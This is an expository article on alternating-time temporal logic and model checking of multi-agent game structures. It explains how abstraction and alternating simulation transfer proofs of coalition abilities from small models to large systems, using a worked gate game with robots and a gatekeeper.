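# Verifying What Coalitions of Agents Can Enforce, by Abstraction and Alternating Simulation

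## What a coalition can enforce: games, strategies and alternating-time temporal logic

A coalition property of a multi-agent system is a statement that some group of agents can bring about an outcome whatever the other agents do. For a railway junction, one such property is "The controller can keep the train out of the crossing, however the train behaves." This is different from claiming that the train might stay out, or that it always will. A computer can check a coalition property by solving a game on the system's states, but real systems usually have far too many states for that. The standard solution is to solve the game on a much smaller abstract model, then use a mathematical relation between the model and the concrete system to transfer the answer. The basic relation is alternating simulation, which preserves only some answers. Which ones it preserves depends on exactly what "can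 bring about" means.

The underlying method is model checking. A model checker takes a finite description of how a system moves from state to state and a formula of temporal logic (a logic for statements about change over time), and decides by exhaustive search whether the formula holds. Nobody has to write a proof, and when the formula fails, most checkers produce a run of the system that shows why. *Model Checking*, the paper by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis for their 2007 Turing Award, describes the method and a widely used temporal logic called computation tree logic (CTL). A CTL formula puts a path quantifier, either A ("along all futures") or E ("along some future"), in front of a temporal operator: X for "in the next state", F for "at some point", G for "always", or U for "until". For example, AG ¬(c₁ ∧ c₂) means that, along all futures, processes 1 and 2 are never in their critical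 sections at the same time.

A and E suit a closed system, where it does not matter who makes which choice. It does matter in a multi-agent system, where we may ask whether one party can make its own choices so that a property holds no matter what the others choose. This condition falls between "always" and "sometimes". *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a logic built around that question, with games as its models.

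### Games, strategies and outcomes

A concurrent game structure consists of

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to k;
- a finite set Q of states, each with a label listing the atomic propositions (basic facts) true there;
- for every agent a and state q, a finite, non-empty set of actions open to a at q;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and one action per agent and returns exactly one next state.

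All agents act at once, and an agent with nothing to decide at a state has only one action there. *Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) uses an older kind of model, the alternating transition system. In this model, each agent chooses a set of acceptable next states, and the system moves to the single state that all the chosen sets share.

We use a small example, the gate game, throughout. Two robots, agents 1 and 2, want to pass through a gate. A gatekeeper, agent 3, opens either the left gate or the right one. The robots see which gate is open, and then each picks left or right. If both pick the open gate, they get through. Otherwise they jam. Either result is permanent.

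| State | Who has a choice | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | agent 3: open left or open right | "left open" or "right open" |
| left open | robots 1 and 2: left or right each | "through" if both pick left, otherwise "jam" |
| right open | robots 1 and 2: left or right each | "through" if both pick right, otherwise "jam" |
| through | nobody | through |
| jam | nobody | jam |

That makes five states and twelve transitions, counting one transition for each joint choice: two at "start", four at each of the two "open" states, and one at each of the two end states.

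A strategy for an agent is a function that maps each history, a finite, non-empty sequence of states, to an action available to the agent in the last state. A memoryless strategy depends only on that last state. A joint strategy for a coalition A consists of one strategy for each member. Its outcomes from a state q are all the infinite state sequences that start in q and can occur while the members of A follow it. These outcomes cover every combination of actions available to the other agents, who need not follow a strategy or have a particular goal.

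Coalition properties are a limited guide to actual behaviour for two reasons. First, the model treats a coalition as a set of agents with a joint plan and doesn't explain how they agreed on it. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023), a study of which coalitions would want to break away from a plan, assumes that some outside mechanism makes agreements binding. Second, as the same paper points out, a worst-case guarantee has to cover replies that the remaining agents would never rationally choose. A coalition may therefore fail the formal test for an outcome it can count on in practice.

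### The logic ATL

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces CTL's two path quantifiers with a family of them, one for each coalition A, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Its formulas follow the grammar

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ),

where p is an atomic proposition and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ abbreviates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). Propositions, negation and "or" have their usual meaning at a state. For the rest, write λ[i] for the i-th state of a sequence λ, counting from 0:

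- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ holds at q if A has a joint strategy such that, for every outcome λ from q, φ holds at λ[1].
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ holds at q if A has a joint strategy such that, for every outcome λ from q, φ holds at every λ[i].
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) holds at q if A has a joint strategy such that every outcome λ from q reaches some λ[i] where ψ holds, with φ true at all positions before i.

CTL is the part of this logic that uses only two coalitions, the empty one and the coalition of all agents. The empty coalition constrains nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ ranges over all paths and is equivalent to A. The coalition of all agents has no opponents, so it can choose any single path, and ⟨⟨all⟩⟩ is equivalent to E. In the gate game, EF through is true at "start" and AF through is false, so getting through is possible but not inevitable. CTL has no formula to express which agents decide whether it happens.

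Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cache-coherence protocol, in which no processor should ever permanently lose access to a memory cell. Engineers had written this in CTL as "it is always possible that processor a eventually reads, and possible that it eventually writes". That formula is true even if a can read only when every other processor cooperates. Replacing the two possibilities with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write gives the intended guarantee that a can get access whatever the other processors do. The ATL version is also preserved under composition. If a component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ on its own, so does any larger system containing it, whereas EF φ can become false when other components are added.

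Formulas nest, and most of the logic's expressive power comes from this. In the railway example the requirement

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out)

means that at every reachable state where the train is outside without permission, the controller has a way to keep it outside forever. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, give the example ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩X p: agent a can permanently take away coalition B's power to force p in one step. The inner formula starts from a clean slate at each state. When it comes to evaluating what B can do, a is one of B's opponents and may take any action, including ones that its own outer strategy rules out.

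### There is a strategy such that, for all replies

Every clause for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ has the form "there exists a joint strategy such that for all outcomes ...". Bulling and colleagues remark that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ therefore combines the two standard operators of modal logic, possibility and necessity, as ∃ followed by ∀. Swapping the two quantifiers gives a weaker statement that is easy to mistake for the original.

Suppose the gate game changes so that agent 3 opens a gate at the same moment the robots choose. For each gate agent 3 might open, there is still a pair of choices that gets the robots through. But no single pair works for both gates, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X through is false at "start". In the original game the robots move second, and their strategy is a function of the current state, so one fixed function can choose left at "left open" and right at "right open". An agent's strategy already accounts for whatever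 the agent can legitimately react to, and the quantifier "for all replies" ranges over what it cannot react to.

Agent 3 cannot force its result in the altered game either. Whichever gate it opens, the robots may pick that one, so ⟨⟨3⟩⟩X ¬through is also false. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) uses a similar two-player game to stress that when a coalition has no strategy for φ, its opponents may have no strategy for ¬φ. ATL also has a dual quantifier. Aφ abbreviates ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬φ and means that A cannot avoid φ. If A can enforce φ, the others cannot avoid it. The converse holds in turn-based games, where only one agent has a choice at each state, but it can fail when agents choose simultaneously.

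One can also read the semantics as a game played in rounds, where the coalition chooses its actions first and the opponents respond after seeing them, although all agents move simultaneously in the model. A plan that works only if the opponents guess wrong therefore does not count. For the same reason, randomizing does not help the robots here. In the altered game, a mixed action (a probability distribution over actions) could make it likely that they get through, but never certain.

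The set of possible runs does not show what a coalition can enforce. Alur and colleagues describe a process that controls a Boolean variable x and an environment that controls y. In one version, the environment sets y to true or false regardless of what happens to x in the same step. In the other, it can also set y to the new value of x or to the opposite value. The two structures have exactly the same computations, so they satisfy the same statements about all paths or some path from a given state. But the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second version. A relation that compares two systems run by run can therefore miss differences in what coalitions can enforce.

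### Who can do what at the gate

Robots 1 and 2 can together enforce reaching "through" with the joint strategy of both picking whichever gate is open. Agent 3 can begin in two ways, and in both cases every outcome of this strategy ends in "through". So ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through holds at "start".

Robot 1 alone cannot enforce "through". Whatever it does, robot 2 can cause a "jam" by picking right at "left open" or left at "right open". The coalition {1,3} also fails, because the gatekeeper, agent 3, cannot affect the outcome once the gate is open. Adding members to a coalition never reduces what it can enforce, because the original members' strategy still works whatever the new members do. So only {1,2} and {1,2,3} can enforce "through".

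But robot 1 alone can prevent it. If it always picks the shut gate, every outcome ends in "jam", so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬through holds at "start". Robot 2 can do the same. Agent 3 can neither get the robots through if one of them refuses nor keep them out if both pick correctly.

### Computing the answer

The number of strategies is infinite, and even the memoryless ones multiply quickly, so a checker does not try them out. It works backwards from the goal instead. The one ingredient is an operator Pre(A, S), for a coalition A and a set of states S:

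Pre(A, S) is the set of states at which coalition A has a joint action that ensures the next state is in S, whatever joint action the other agents take.

These are the states from which A can force the next step into S, and they are also exactly the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X holds of S. To decide ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p, start with the set of states where p is true and keep adding the states in Pre(A, current set) until nothing new appears. For "until", Laroussinie and colleagues write the procedure as an equation,

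⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q) ≡ μZ. (q ∨ (p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z)),

where μZ stands for the smallest set Z that satisfies it. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p the computation runs the other way. It starts with all the states where p is true and throws out those from which A cannot force the next state to stay inside, and it repeats this until the set is stable. For a nested formula the checker deals with the innermost subformulas first and treats each result as a new label on the states.

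Four of the gate questions come out as follows.

| Formula | First set | After one round | After two rounds | At "start" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through | through | adds "left open" and "right open" | adds "start" | true |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F through | through | adds nothing | | false |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬through | all except "through" | removes nothing | | true |
| ⟨⟨3⟩⟩G ¬through | all except "through" | removes "left open" and "right open" | removes "start" | false |

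In the first row, "left open" enters the set because the joint action (left, left) leads to "through" whatever agent 3 does, and "right open" enters likewise. "Start" enters a round later because, although the robots have no choice there, both of agent 3's options lead into the set. "Jam" never enters, since it leads only to itself. In the second row, the computation stops at once because at neither "open" state does robot 1 have an action that robot 2 cannot spoil. In the last row, the set shrinks. "Start" at first appears safe for agent 3 because its successors are still in the set, but it is removed once they have been.

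The procedure also yields a strategy. Each state is added in some round because a joint action of the coalition forces the play from there into states added in earlier rounds. If the coalition plays that action in each state, every step brings the play at least one round closer to the goal, so the play eventually reaches it. The action depends only on the current state, so memoryless strategies are enough for every ATL formula, even though the definition allows strategies that use the whole history. This argument assumes that every agent sees the current state. Agents that do not must follow uniform strategies, which pick the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. According to *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023), the backward computation does not carry over to these strategies.

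### What it costs when the states are listed

Alur and colleagues proved that ATL model checking takes time O(m·ℓ) for a structure with m transitions and a formula of length ℓ. The proof turns the concurrent game into a turn-based one by adding a state for each joint action of the coalition. The coalition moves from an original state to one of the added states, and the opponents move from there. For {1,2} in the gate game, this adds eleven states to the original five. The problem is then reachability in a graph where some nodes must have one good successor and others must have only good successors, which can be solved in linear time.

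The problem is also PTIME-complete, even for one fixed formula, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. With the formula fixed, CTL needs only the resources for ordinary graph search. In theory, then, moving from "some path" to "some coalition" makes the problem only slightly harder.

In the extended logic ATL\*, a coalition may need a strategy with memory. ATL\* allows any combination of temporal operators after a single ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, so it can express that a coalition makes two things happen infinitely often under one strategy. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives an example similar to the gate game. Two warehouse robots must pick the same loading bay, left or right, to move a pallet, while other traffic may block the aisle. If they are blocked or disagree, they go to a recovery state in which the next attempt is free of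 traffic. The goal is to serve both bays infinitely often, and no memoryless joint strategy achieves it. If the robots always agree on the same bay at the staging point, the traffic can leave the aisle clear, and the other bay is never served. If they always disagree there, every attempt goes through recovery, where their fixed choice serves at most one bay. The robots can achieve the goal with one bit of memory that records which bay came last.

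Checking ATL\* is 2EXPTIME-complete. The doubly exponential worst-case time comes from the formula, which the algorithm has to translate into an automaton of doubly exponential size. For formulas of bounded length, checking takes polynomial time in the size of the structure. Because people write short formulas but check them against large structures, Alur and colleagues consider the running time for a fixed formula, as a function of the structure's size, to be of particular practical interest.

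### Why the states cannot all be listed

The bound is linear in the size of the structure, but the structure can be very large. A state where k agents have two actions each has 2ᵏ outgoing transitions, one for each joint action. With twenty robots instead of two, all of whom must pick the open gate, the gate game still has five states but has 2,097,156 transitions. A compact encoding avoids writing them out, but makes model checking harder in terms of the input size. Laroussinie and colleagues showed that when the number of agents can vary, ATL model checking is complete for the class Δ₂ᵖ on alternating transition systems, and for Δ₃ᵖ on game structures whose transition function is given by Boolean formulas. Both classes contain NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either case would prove P = NP.

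The growth in states is worse. A system with n Boolean variables can have 2ⁿ states, and Clarke and colleagues note that n processes with m states each can have mⁿ together. This is the state explosion problem, and it affects every model checker. If each of the twenty robots can stand in one of ten positions, the positions alone give 10²⁰ states. According to the Turing Award paper, checkers that list states one at a time can handle around a million states. Six such robots already reach that limit, and a computer a thousand times larger would allow only three more.

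A checker receives a model with 10²⁰ states as a short program in a modelling language, which defines the states implicitly. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (2006), measured complexity relative to the size of that program, using a simplified form of the language behind MOCHA, an early ATL checker. By this measure, ATL model checking is EXPTIME-complete, and even the fragment that has only the "next" operator is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether a formula has any model has the same complexity in each case, though people usually regard that problem as much harder than checking one model. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no encoding will remove the difficulty in general. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, conclude that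 the familiar explicit-state results can badly understate the difficulty of verification in practice.

Symbolic checkers can avoid the worst case by storing a whole set of states as one compact data structure and applying Pre to it in bulk. They have handled many systems with astronomical numbers of states. But the Pre step can be hard in a game. Alur and colleagues observe that, for systems with Boolean variables, deciding whether some next state is good is a satisfiability problem in NP, whereas deciding whether a coalition can force a good next state may need PSPACE or even NEXPTIME, already with two players.

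Clarke and colleagues put abstraction first among the strategies for coping with large state spaces. Abstraction means dropping the detail that does not matter and checking what is left. For coalition properties, deciding what does not matter takes care. Suppose we merge "left open" and "right open" into a single state, "open". The joint action (left, left) now leads to "through" or to "jam", depending on which gate is open. The model no longer records this, so either the robots or their opponents must be allowed to choose the outcome. If the opponents choose, the robots cannot guarantee getting through in the model, although they can in the original system. If the robots choose, the answer happens to be right here. But if agent 3 could also keep both gates shut, merging that third state with the other two would give the robots a power they lack in the original system.

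The trouble disappears if we also rename the robots' actions, from "left" and "right" to "the open gate" and "the shut gate". The two states then behave identically, and any formula about what a coalition can enforce has the same truth value in the merged model as in the original, provided it does not mention which gate was open. An action in the small model stands for different actions in different concrete states, and the merger works because each move on one side has a counterpart on the other with the same effect.

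## Alternating simulation and the properties it preserves

To transfer an answer from a small model to a large system, we need a relation that pairs their states and tracks who makes which choice. Simulation, which Robin Milner introduced in 1971, is the usual relation for comparing two systems step by step. A state s′ simulates a state s if both have the same label and, for every transition from s to a state t, there is a transition from s′ to a state that simulates t. If a specification simulates an implementation, the implementation refines the specification, meaning that the specification allows every step the implementation can take.

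Simulation treats all transitions alike, whoever causes them. With the gate game as the specification, an engineer could build robots that always pick left and model them with a gatekeeper that only opens the left gate. This implementation refines the specification because its only run, in which the robots get through, is also a run of the gate game. But the robots get through only because the engineer removed one of the gatekeeper's options.

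In their 1998 paper on refinement, Alur and colleagues identified the problem that a component can "refine" its specification by constraining its environment, for example by refusing some inputs. Earlier remedies required the component's model to accept every possible behaviour of the environment and to contain any assumptions about it. Alur and colleagues instead model the environment as a separate agent, so one can ask whether some chosen agents refine their specification without constraining the others.

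### The relation and its game

Let M be the abstract model and C the concrete system. They have the same agents and the same atomic propositions, but their states and actions may differ, and a prime marks those of C. A relation H between states of M and states of C is an A-simulation from M to C, for a coalition A, if every pair (s, s′) in H meets two conditions:

1. The states s and s′ have the same label.
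2. For every joint action a of A at s, there is a joint action a′ of A at s′ such that, for every joint action b′ of the other agents at s′, there is a joint action b of the other agents at s for which the pair (δ(s, a, b), δ′(s′, a′, b′)) is again in H.

C A-simulates M if some A-simulation contains the pair of initial states. Condition 2 makes a′ at least as constraining as a, because every response the opponents have to a′ in the concrete system corresponds to a response they have to a in the model.

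The four quantifiers in condition 2 describe one round of a game between an antagonist, who tries to show that C falls short of M, and a protagonist, who tries to show that it does not. A round from a pair (s, s′) goes as follows.

1. The antagonist chooses a joint action for A in M.
2. The protagonist chooses a joint action for A in C.
3. The antagonist chooses a joint action for the other agents in C.
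4. The protagonist chooses a joint action for the other agents in M.

If the two new states have different labels, the antagonist wins. Otherwise the next round starts from those states, and the protagonist wins if the play goes on forever. C A-simulates M exactly when the protagonist has a winning strategy from the initial states.

The concrete system C must A-simulate the abstract model M for a proof of A's ability in M to carry over to C. The two directions are easy to confuse, but showing that M A-simulates C does not justify this step.

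This relation extends Milner's simulation and reduces to it when A contains all agents or none. If A contains all agents, the other agents have nothing to choose, and the relation is ordinary simulation of M by C, so every step of the model must have a counterpart in the concrete system. If A is empty, only the last two moves of the round remain, and the relation is ordinary simulation of C by M, so every concrete step must have a counterpart in the model. For any other coalition, the model may omit some of A's powers and add to those of A's opponents, but it must not add to A's powers or omit any of its opponents' powers.

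### A three-state model of the gate

We now build a small model of the gate game for the coalition {1,2}. We merge "left open" and "right open" into one state, "open", and give each robot a single action there, "go", which leads to "through". At "start", agent 3 also has a single action, which leads to "open". We leave out "jam" because no action in the model leads to it. The only atomic propositions are "through" and "jam", so "start" and all the open-gate states have the same, empty label.

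The model has three states and three transitions, while the concrete game has five states and twelve transitions. Let H pair "start" with "start", "open" with both "left open" and "right open", and "through" with "through". The labels agree in all four pairs, and checking condition 2 takes one line for each pair.

| State in M | State in C | Robots' action in M | Matching action in C | Next state in C | Next state in M |
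|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | wait | wait | "left open" or "right open", as agent 3 chooses | open |
| open | left open | go | both pick left | through | through |
| open | right open | go | both pick right | through | through |
| through | through | stay | stay | through | through |

Each line ends in a pair that is in H, so the concrete game {1,2}-simulates the model. The abstract move "go" stands for left-left in one concrete state and for right-right in the other. The backward computation on M starts with "through", then adds "open" and then "start", so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through holds in M and therefore in the gate game.

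With twenty robots, the model for the coalition of all twenty still has three transitions, and the table still has four lines. To check a line, we only need to consider one matching action and the opponents' replies to it. We can ignore the million or so joint actions in which some robot chooses differently.

A formula that is false in M can still be true in the gate game. For example, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F jam is false in M, which has no "jam" state, but true in the gate game, where the robots can jam the gate by disagreeing. We removed that ability when we reduced the robots' options to "go".

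Now suppose agent 3 can also keep both gates shut, the case in which a careless merger goes wrong. The antagonist in the simulation game exposes the error in two rounds. It first has agent 3 keep both gates shut in C, and the protagonist can only reply by moving to "open" in M. The antagonist then plays "go" in M. Every reply in C leads to "jam", so the labels no longer match.

### Turning an abstract strategy into a concrete one

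The table matches single moves, whereas an ability is a strategy for an unlimited number of moves. Alur and colleagues connect the two with a lemma. Suppose H is an A-simulation from M to C and contains the pair (s, s′). Then for every joint strategy F of A in M, there is a joint strategy F′ of A in C such that, for every outcome λ′ of F′ from s′, there is an outcome λ of F from s for which H contains (λ[i], λ′[i]) at every position i.

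To follow F′, the coalition plays in C while keeping track of an imaginary play of M. The imaginary play starts at s, and its last state is always one that H pairs with the current concrete state. Each step has three parts.

1. The coalition looks up the joint action a that F gives for the history of the imaginary play.
2. It performs in C the action a′ that matches a under condition 2.
3. When C moves to a new state t′, the coalition extends the imaginary play by a state t that can follow a in M and that H pairs with t′. Condition 2 guarantees that there is one.

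In the gate game, suppose agent 3 opens the right gate. The imaginary play moves from "start" to "open", where the abstract strategy is "go". At "right open", the robots match "go" by both picking right. If agent 3 opens the left gate instead, the imaginary play is the same, but the robots both pick left.

Demangeon, Dima and Varacca (2023), in *Observational Preorders for Alternating Transition Systems*, describe the last two parts of the step with two functions. One takes the current pair of states and the abstract action and returns the matching concrete action. The other takes the same inputs plus the new concrete state and returns the next abstract state. Neither function depends on the opponents' later moves, so the coalition can apply both as it plays, and a proof of the relation also shows how to build a concrete controller. *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through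 bisimulation* (2024) uses a transfer of this kind for games that mix discrete moves with continuous clocks and variables. The plan is to relate a class of these games to simpler ones for which an algorithm can construct strategies, and then to translate the strategies back.

Alur and colleagues remark that the lemma also holds for memoryless strategies. This is true if H pairs each concrete state with only one abstract state, as it does when the abstraction merges states, because the coalition can then determine the imaginary state from the concrete one. Without this condition, the coalition may need memory. Suppose a one-agent model passes through two states labelled p and then stays in a state labelled q. The concrete system has one p-state, where the agent can remain or move to q. The concrete system simulates the model, but to reproduce its run the agent must remain in the p-state for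 one step and then leave, which no memoryless strategy can do.

The construction also requires every member of A to see the concrete state, since they must all keep track of the same imaginary play. Hidden information breaks this assumption, and the repair is easy to get wrong. In *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) corrected their own earlier relation for this setting because it had failed to preserve even plain ATL.

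### The preservation theorem

The formulas that A-simulation preserves form a fragment of ATL:

φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ).

Unlike the full logic, the fragment allows negation only in front of atomic propositions and requires every strategic operator to name the same coalition A. In *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*, Zhang and Pang (2010) describe these formulas as expressing what the agents in A can enforce no matter what the others do, and prove that a probabilistic version of alternating simulation preserves a similar fragment.

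Alur and colleagues proved that C A-simulates M if and only if every formula of the fragment that is true at the initial state of M is also true at the initial state of C. The same holds for the corresponding fragment of ATL\*.

The proof from left to right is by induction on the formula, for all pairs (s, s′) in H at once. Atomic propositions and their negations have the same truth value at s and s′ because the labels agree. The cases for "and" and "or" follow directly from the induction hypothesis. If ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at s, A has a joint strategy F that guarantees ψ in M. The lemma gives a concrete strategy F′ and pairs each outcome of F′ with an outcome of F. The outcome of F satisfies ψ, and by the induction hypothesis every subformula true at one of its positions is also true at the same position of the paired outcome of F′. So every outcome of F′ satisfies ψ, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at s′.

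Both restrictions are necessary, as the three-state model of the gate shows. The induction hypothesis guarantees only that formulas true in M are also true in C, so a strategic formula that is false in M may still be true in C, and its negation need not be preserved. For example, ¬⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F jam is true in the model but false in the gate game. The lemma also does not cover strategies of other coalitions. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F through is true in the model, where robot 2 can only "go", but false in the gate game, where robot 2 can jam the gate.

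For the converse, suppose C does not A-simulate M. Then the antagonist can win the simulation game, and in finite structures there is a number n of rounds within which this happens. From the winning strategy, we can construct a formula that is true in M and false in C. If n is 0, the labels of s and s′ already differ, and an atomic proposition or its negation will do. For larger n, let a be the antagonist's first choice for A in M. Against each possible reply a′, the antagonist has a concrete next state t′ such that every abstract state t that can follow a loses to t′ in fewer rounds. By induction, there is a formula φ(t, t′) that is true at t and false at t′. The formula we want is

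⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⋁ₜ ⋀ₜ′ φ(t, t′),

where t ranges over the states that can follow a and t′ over the antagonist's choices, one for each reply a′. In M, the coalition makes it true by playing a. In C, whichever a′ the coalition plays, the opponents can move to the corresponding t′, where every part of the disjunction is false.

For the gate that agent 3 can keep shut, this produces ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X through, with one "next" for each of the antagonist's two rounds. The formula is true in the three-state model and false in the concrete game. The converse means that no weaker relation preserves the whole fragment. But a particular formula may have the same value in M and C even when the relation fails, so the failure does not refute the property one wanted to prove.

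### One coalition at a time

"C {1,2}-simulates M" concerns only the powers of {1,2}, not how similar the two games are overall. Alur and colleagues list three conclusions that do not follow from it.

The relation for a coalition does not imply the relation for its subsets. Their example has two processes, a and b, and two Boolean variables, x and y, both initially false. In the original system, a can switch x to true, b can switch y to true, and a true variable stays true. In the variant, b chooses the values of both variables as long as both are false. Together, a and b can bring about the same four combinations of values in the first step of either system, so the variant {a,b}-simulates the original. It also {b}-simulates the original, because b keeps every ability it had. But it does not {a}-simulate the original. When a makes x true in the original, the protagonist has no matching move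 for a in the variant, because b can leave x false. The ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X x is therefore true in the original and false in the variant.

We also cannot combine the relations for two coalitions into one for their union. Suppose a broken version of the gate game in which every choice the robots make at an open gate leads to "jam". In the gate game, robot 1 alone can force a jam by picking the shut gate, and if it picks the open gate, robot 2 decides between "through" and "jam". Robot 1 can match both of these actions in the broken version, since "jam" is a possible result of each. The broken game therefore {1}-simulates the gate game, and it {2}-simulates the gate game for the same reason. It does not {1,2}-simulate the gate game, because the two robots can get through only in the gate game.

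The third conclusion concerns A's opponents. In games with simultaneous choices, they may be able to do more in C than in M, even if A can do in C whatever it can do in M. In the altered gate game from earlier, agent 3 opens a gate at the same moment as the robots choose. In a new version, agent 3 sees their choices first and then opens either the gate they picked or the other one. In both versions, the robots jam if they disagree, and the result depends on agent 3 if they agree. The powers of {1,2} are therefore the same, but agent 3 can guarantee a jam only in the new version.

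A formula that names several coalitions therefore needs a relation that works for all of them. The railway requirement from the first section names both the empty coalition and the controller, so H must be an A-simulation for both. It is not enough to have one relation for each coalition. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca (2014), in *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems*, give two small games with a {1}-simulation and a {1,2}-simulation between them that nevertheless disagree on

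⟨⟨1⟩⟩X (p ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X q).

After the first step, the outer operator relies on a pair of states that is in the {1}-simulation but may not be in the {1,2}-simulation. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require every pair in a single relation to meet both step conditions. They call the result combined simulation and prove that it matches exactly the positive formulas with these two operators.

### Alternating bisimulation

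Allowing negation as well requires the relation to work in both directions. H is an A-bisimulation if it is an A-simulation from M to C and, with its pairs reversed, an A-simulation from C to M. The induction then preserves both truth and falsehood, so M and C agree on every formula whose strategic operators all name A, wherever negations appear. The converse also holds for finite structures, and logicians call this exact match between a bisimulation and a logic the Hennessy-Milner property. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) credits the 1998 paper with the first proof for ATL\* when all agents see the state.

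The gate games with simultaneous and delayed opening are {1,2}-bisimilar, but ⟨⟨3⟩⟩X jam holds in only one of them. To preserve all of ATL, H must be an A-bisimulation for every coalition A. The first section ended with a merger of this kind, in which we renamed the robots' actions "the open gate" and "the shut gate". If agent 3 again has a single action at "start", that model has four states and seven transitions and is accurate for every coalition.

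To be this accurate, the bisimilar model has to represent what happens when any subset of the robots picks the shut gate. With twenty robots, that takes 1,048,579 transitions, about half as many as in the concrete game. The model with three transitions leaves out these cases and can be used to prove only what the twenty robots can achieve together.

Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Suppose that in one system an agent first enters either a room with two exits, x and y, or a room with only exit x. The other system has only the room with two exits. Each system simulates the other, since the room with two exits gives the agent every option that the other room does. But the agent can give up its access to y only in the system with two rooms, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X y is true only there. The two simulations use different pairs of states, and no single relation works in both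 directions.

### Comparing whole strategies

Many requirements are simpler than these nested formulas, with a single strategic operator at the front followed by a temporal property of the resulting run. For these, simulation is a stronger condition than necessary. Alur and colleagues define a weaker relation, alternating trace containment, in which the players choose whole strategies instead of single moves. C A-trace-contains M if, for every joint strategy F of A in M, there is a joint strategy F′ of A in C such that every sequence of labels that can occur under F′ can also occur under F. By the lemma, A-simulation implies A-trace containment.

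The implication does not reverse, as an example by Demangeon and colleagues shows. In the "late choice" game, the opponents first choose between two rooms. One has only exit p, and the other lets the coalition A pick q or r. In the "early choice" game, A chooses the room first, and then the opponents pick the exit: p or q in one room, p or r in the other. In both games, A can guarantee "p or q" and can guarantee "p or r", but it cannot guarantee any one exit. So the two games contain each other's traces. But in the late game, A always ends up in a room where it can guarantee a particular exit. In the early game it never does, so

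⟨⟨A⟩⟩X (⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X q)

is true only in the late game. The early game therefore does not A-simulate the late one.

Alternating trace containment preserves exactly the formulas ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ in which ψ contains no other strategic operator. For a requirement of that form, the extra strength of alternating simulation is useful only for the proof.

Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019), in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, object to both relations from the point of view of software testing, where a tester supplies inputs and sees only outputs. For example, alternating simulation distinguishes a vending machine that can still serve either coffee or tea after the button is pressed from one that fixes the drink, unseen, when it is pressed, although no tester could tell them apart. For alternating trace containment, Janssen and colleagues criticize the order in which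 the players pick their strategies and the use of input strategies that may depend on more than the visible trace. They conclude that it is not a sensible notion of trace containment and recommend a weaker refinement relation. These objections have less force for ATL as defined here, where agents see the states, than when agents act on partial observations. *Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular* (2024) generalizes alternating trace containment to include partial observation and probabilities.

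### The cost of checking the relations

The union of two A-simulations is again an A-simulation, so there is always a largest one. To find it, a computer starts with all pairs of states that have the same label and repeatedly removes every pair that violates condition 2 with respect to the pairs still present, until nothing changes. C A-simulates M if the pair of initial states remains.

For the three-state model and the gate game, seven pairs of states have matching labels. The first pass removes three of them. For example, it removes the pair of "open" in M and "start" in C because "go" leads from "open" to "through", which the robots cannot reach from "start" in one step. The second pass removes nothing, and the four remaining pairs are the ones we checked by hand.

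Each pass except the last removes at least one pair, so the algorithm makes at most one more pass than there are pairs and runs in polynomial time. Alur and colleagues proved that the problem is PTIME-complete, even if one of the two systems is fixed. Deciding A-bisimilarity is also PTIME-complete.

For two systems with n states and m transitions each, this basic algorithm takes time O((n·m)²). Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, reduced the time to O(m²). They represent the four-step game as a graph whose nodes contain sets of possible next states, so that actions with the same possible results share a node. The protagonist tries to avoid mismatched labels forever, and solving a game with this kind of aim takes time linear in the size of the graph. For a thousand states and ten thousand transitions, the bound falls from 10¹⁴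 to 10⁸. They also give an elimination algorithm that is as fast and needs less memory, because it never builds the graph.

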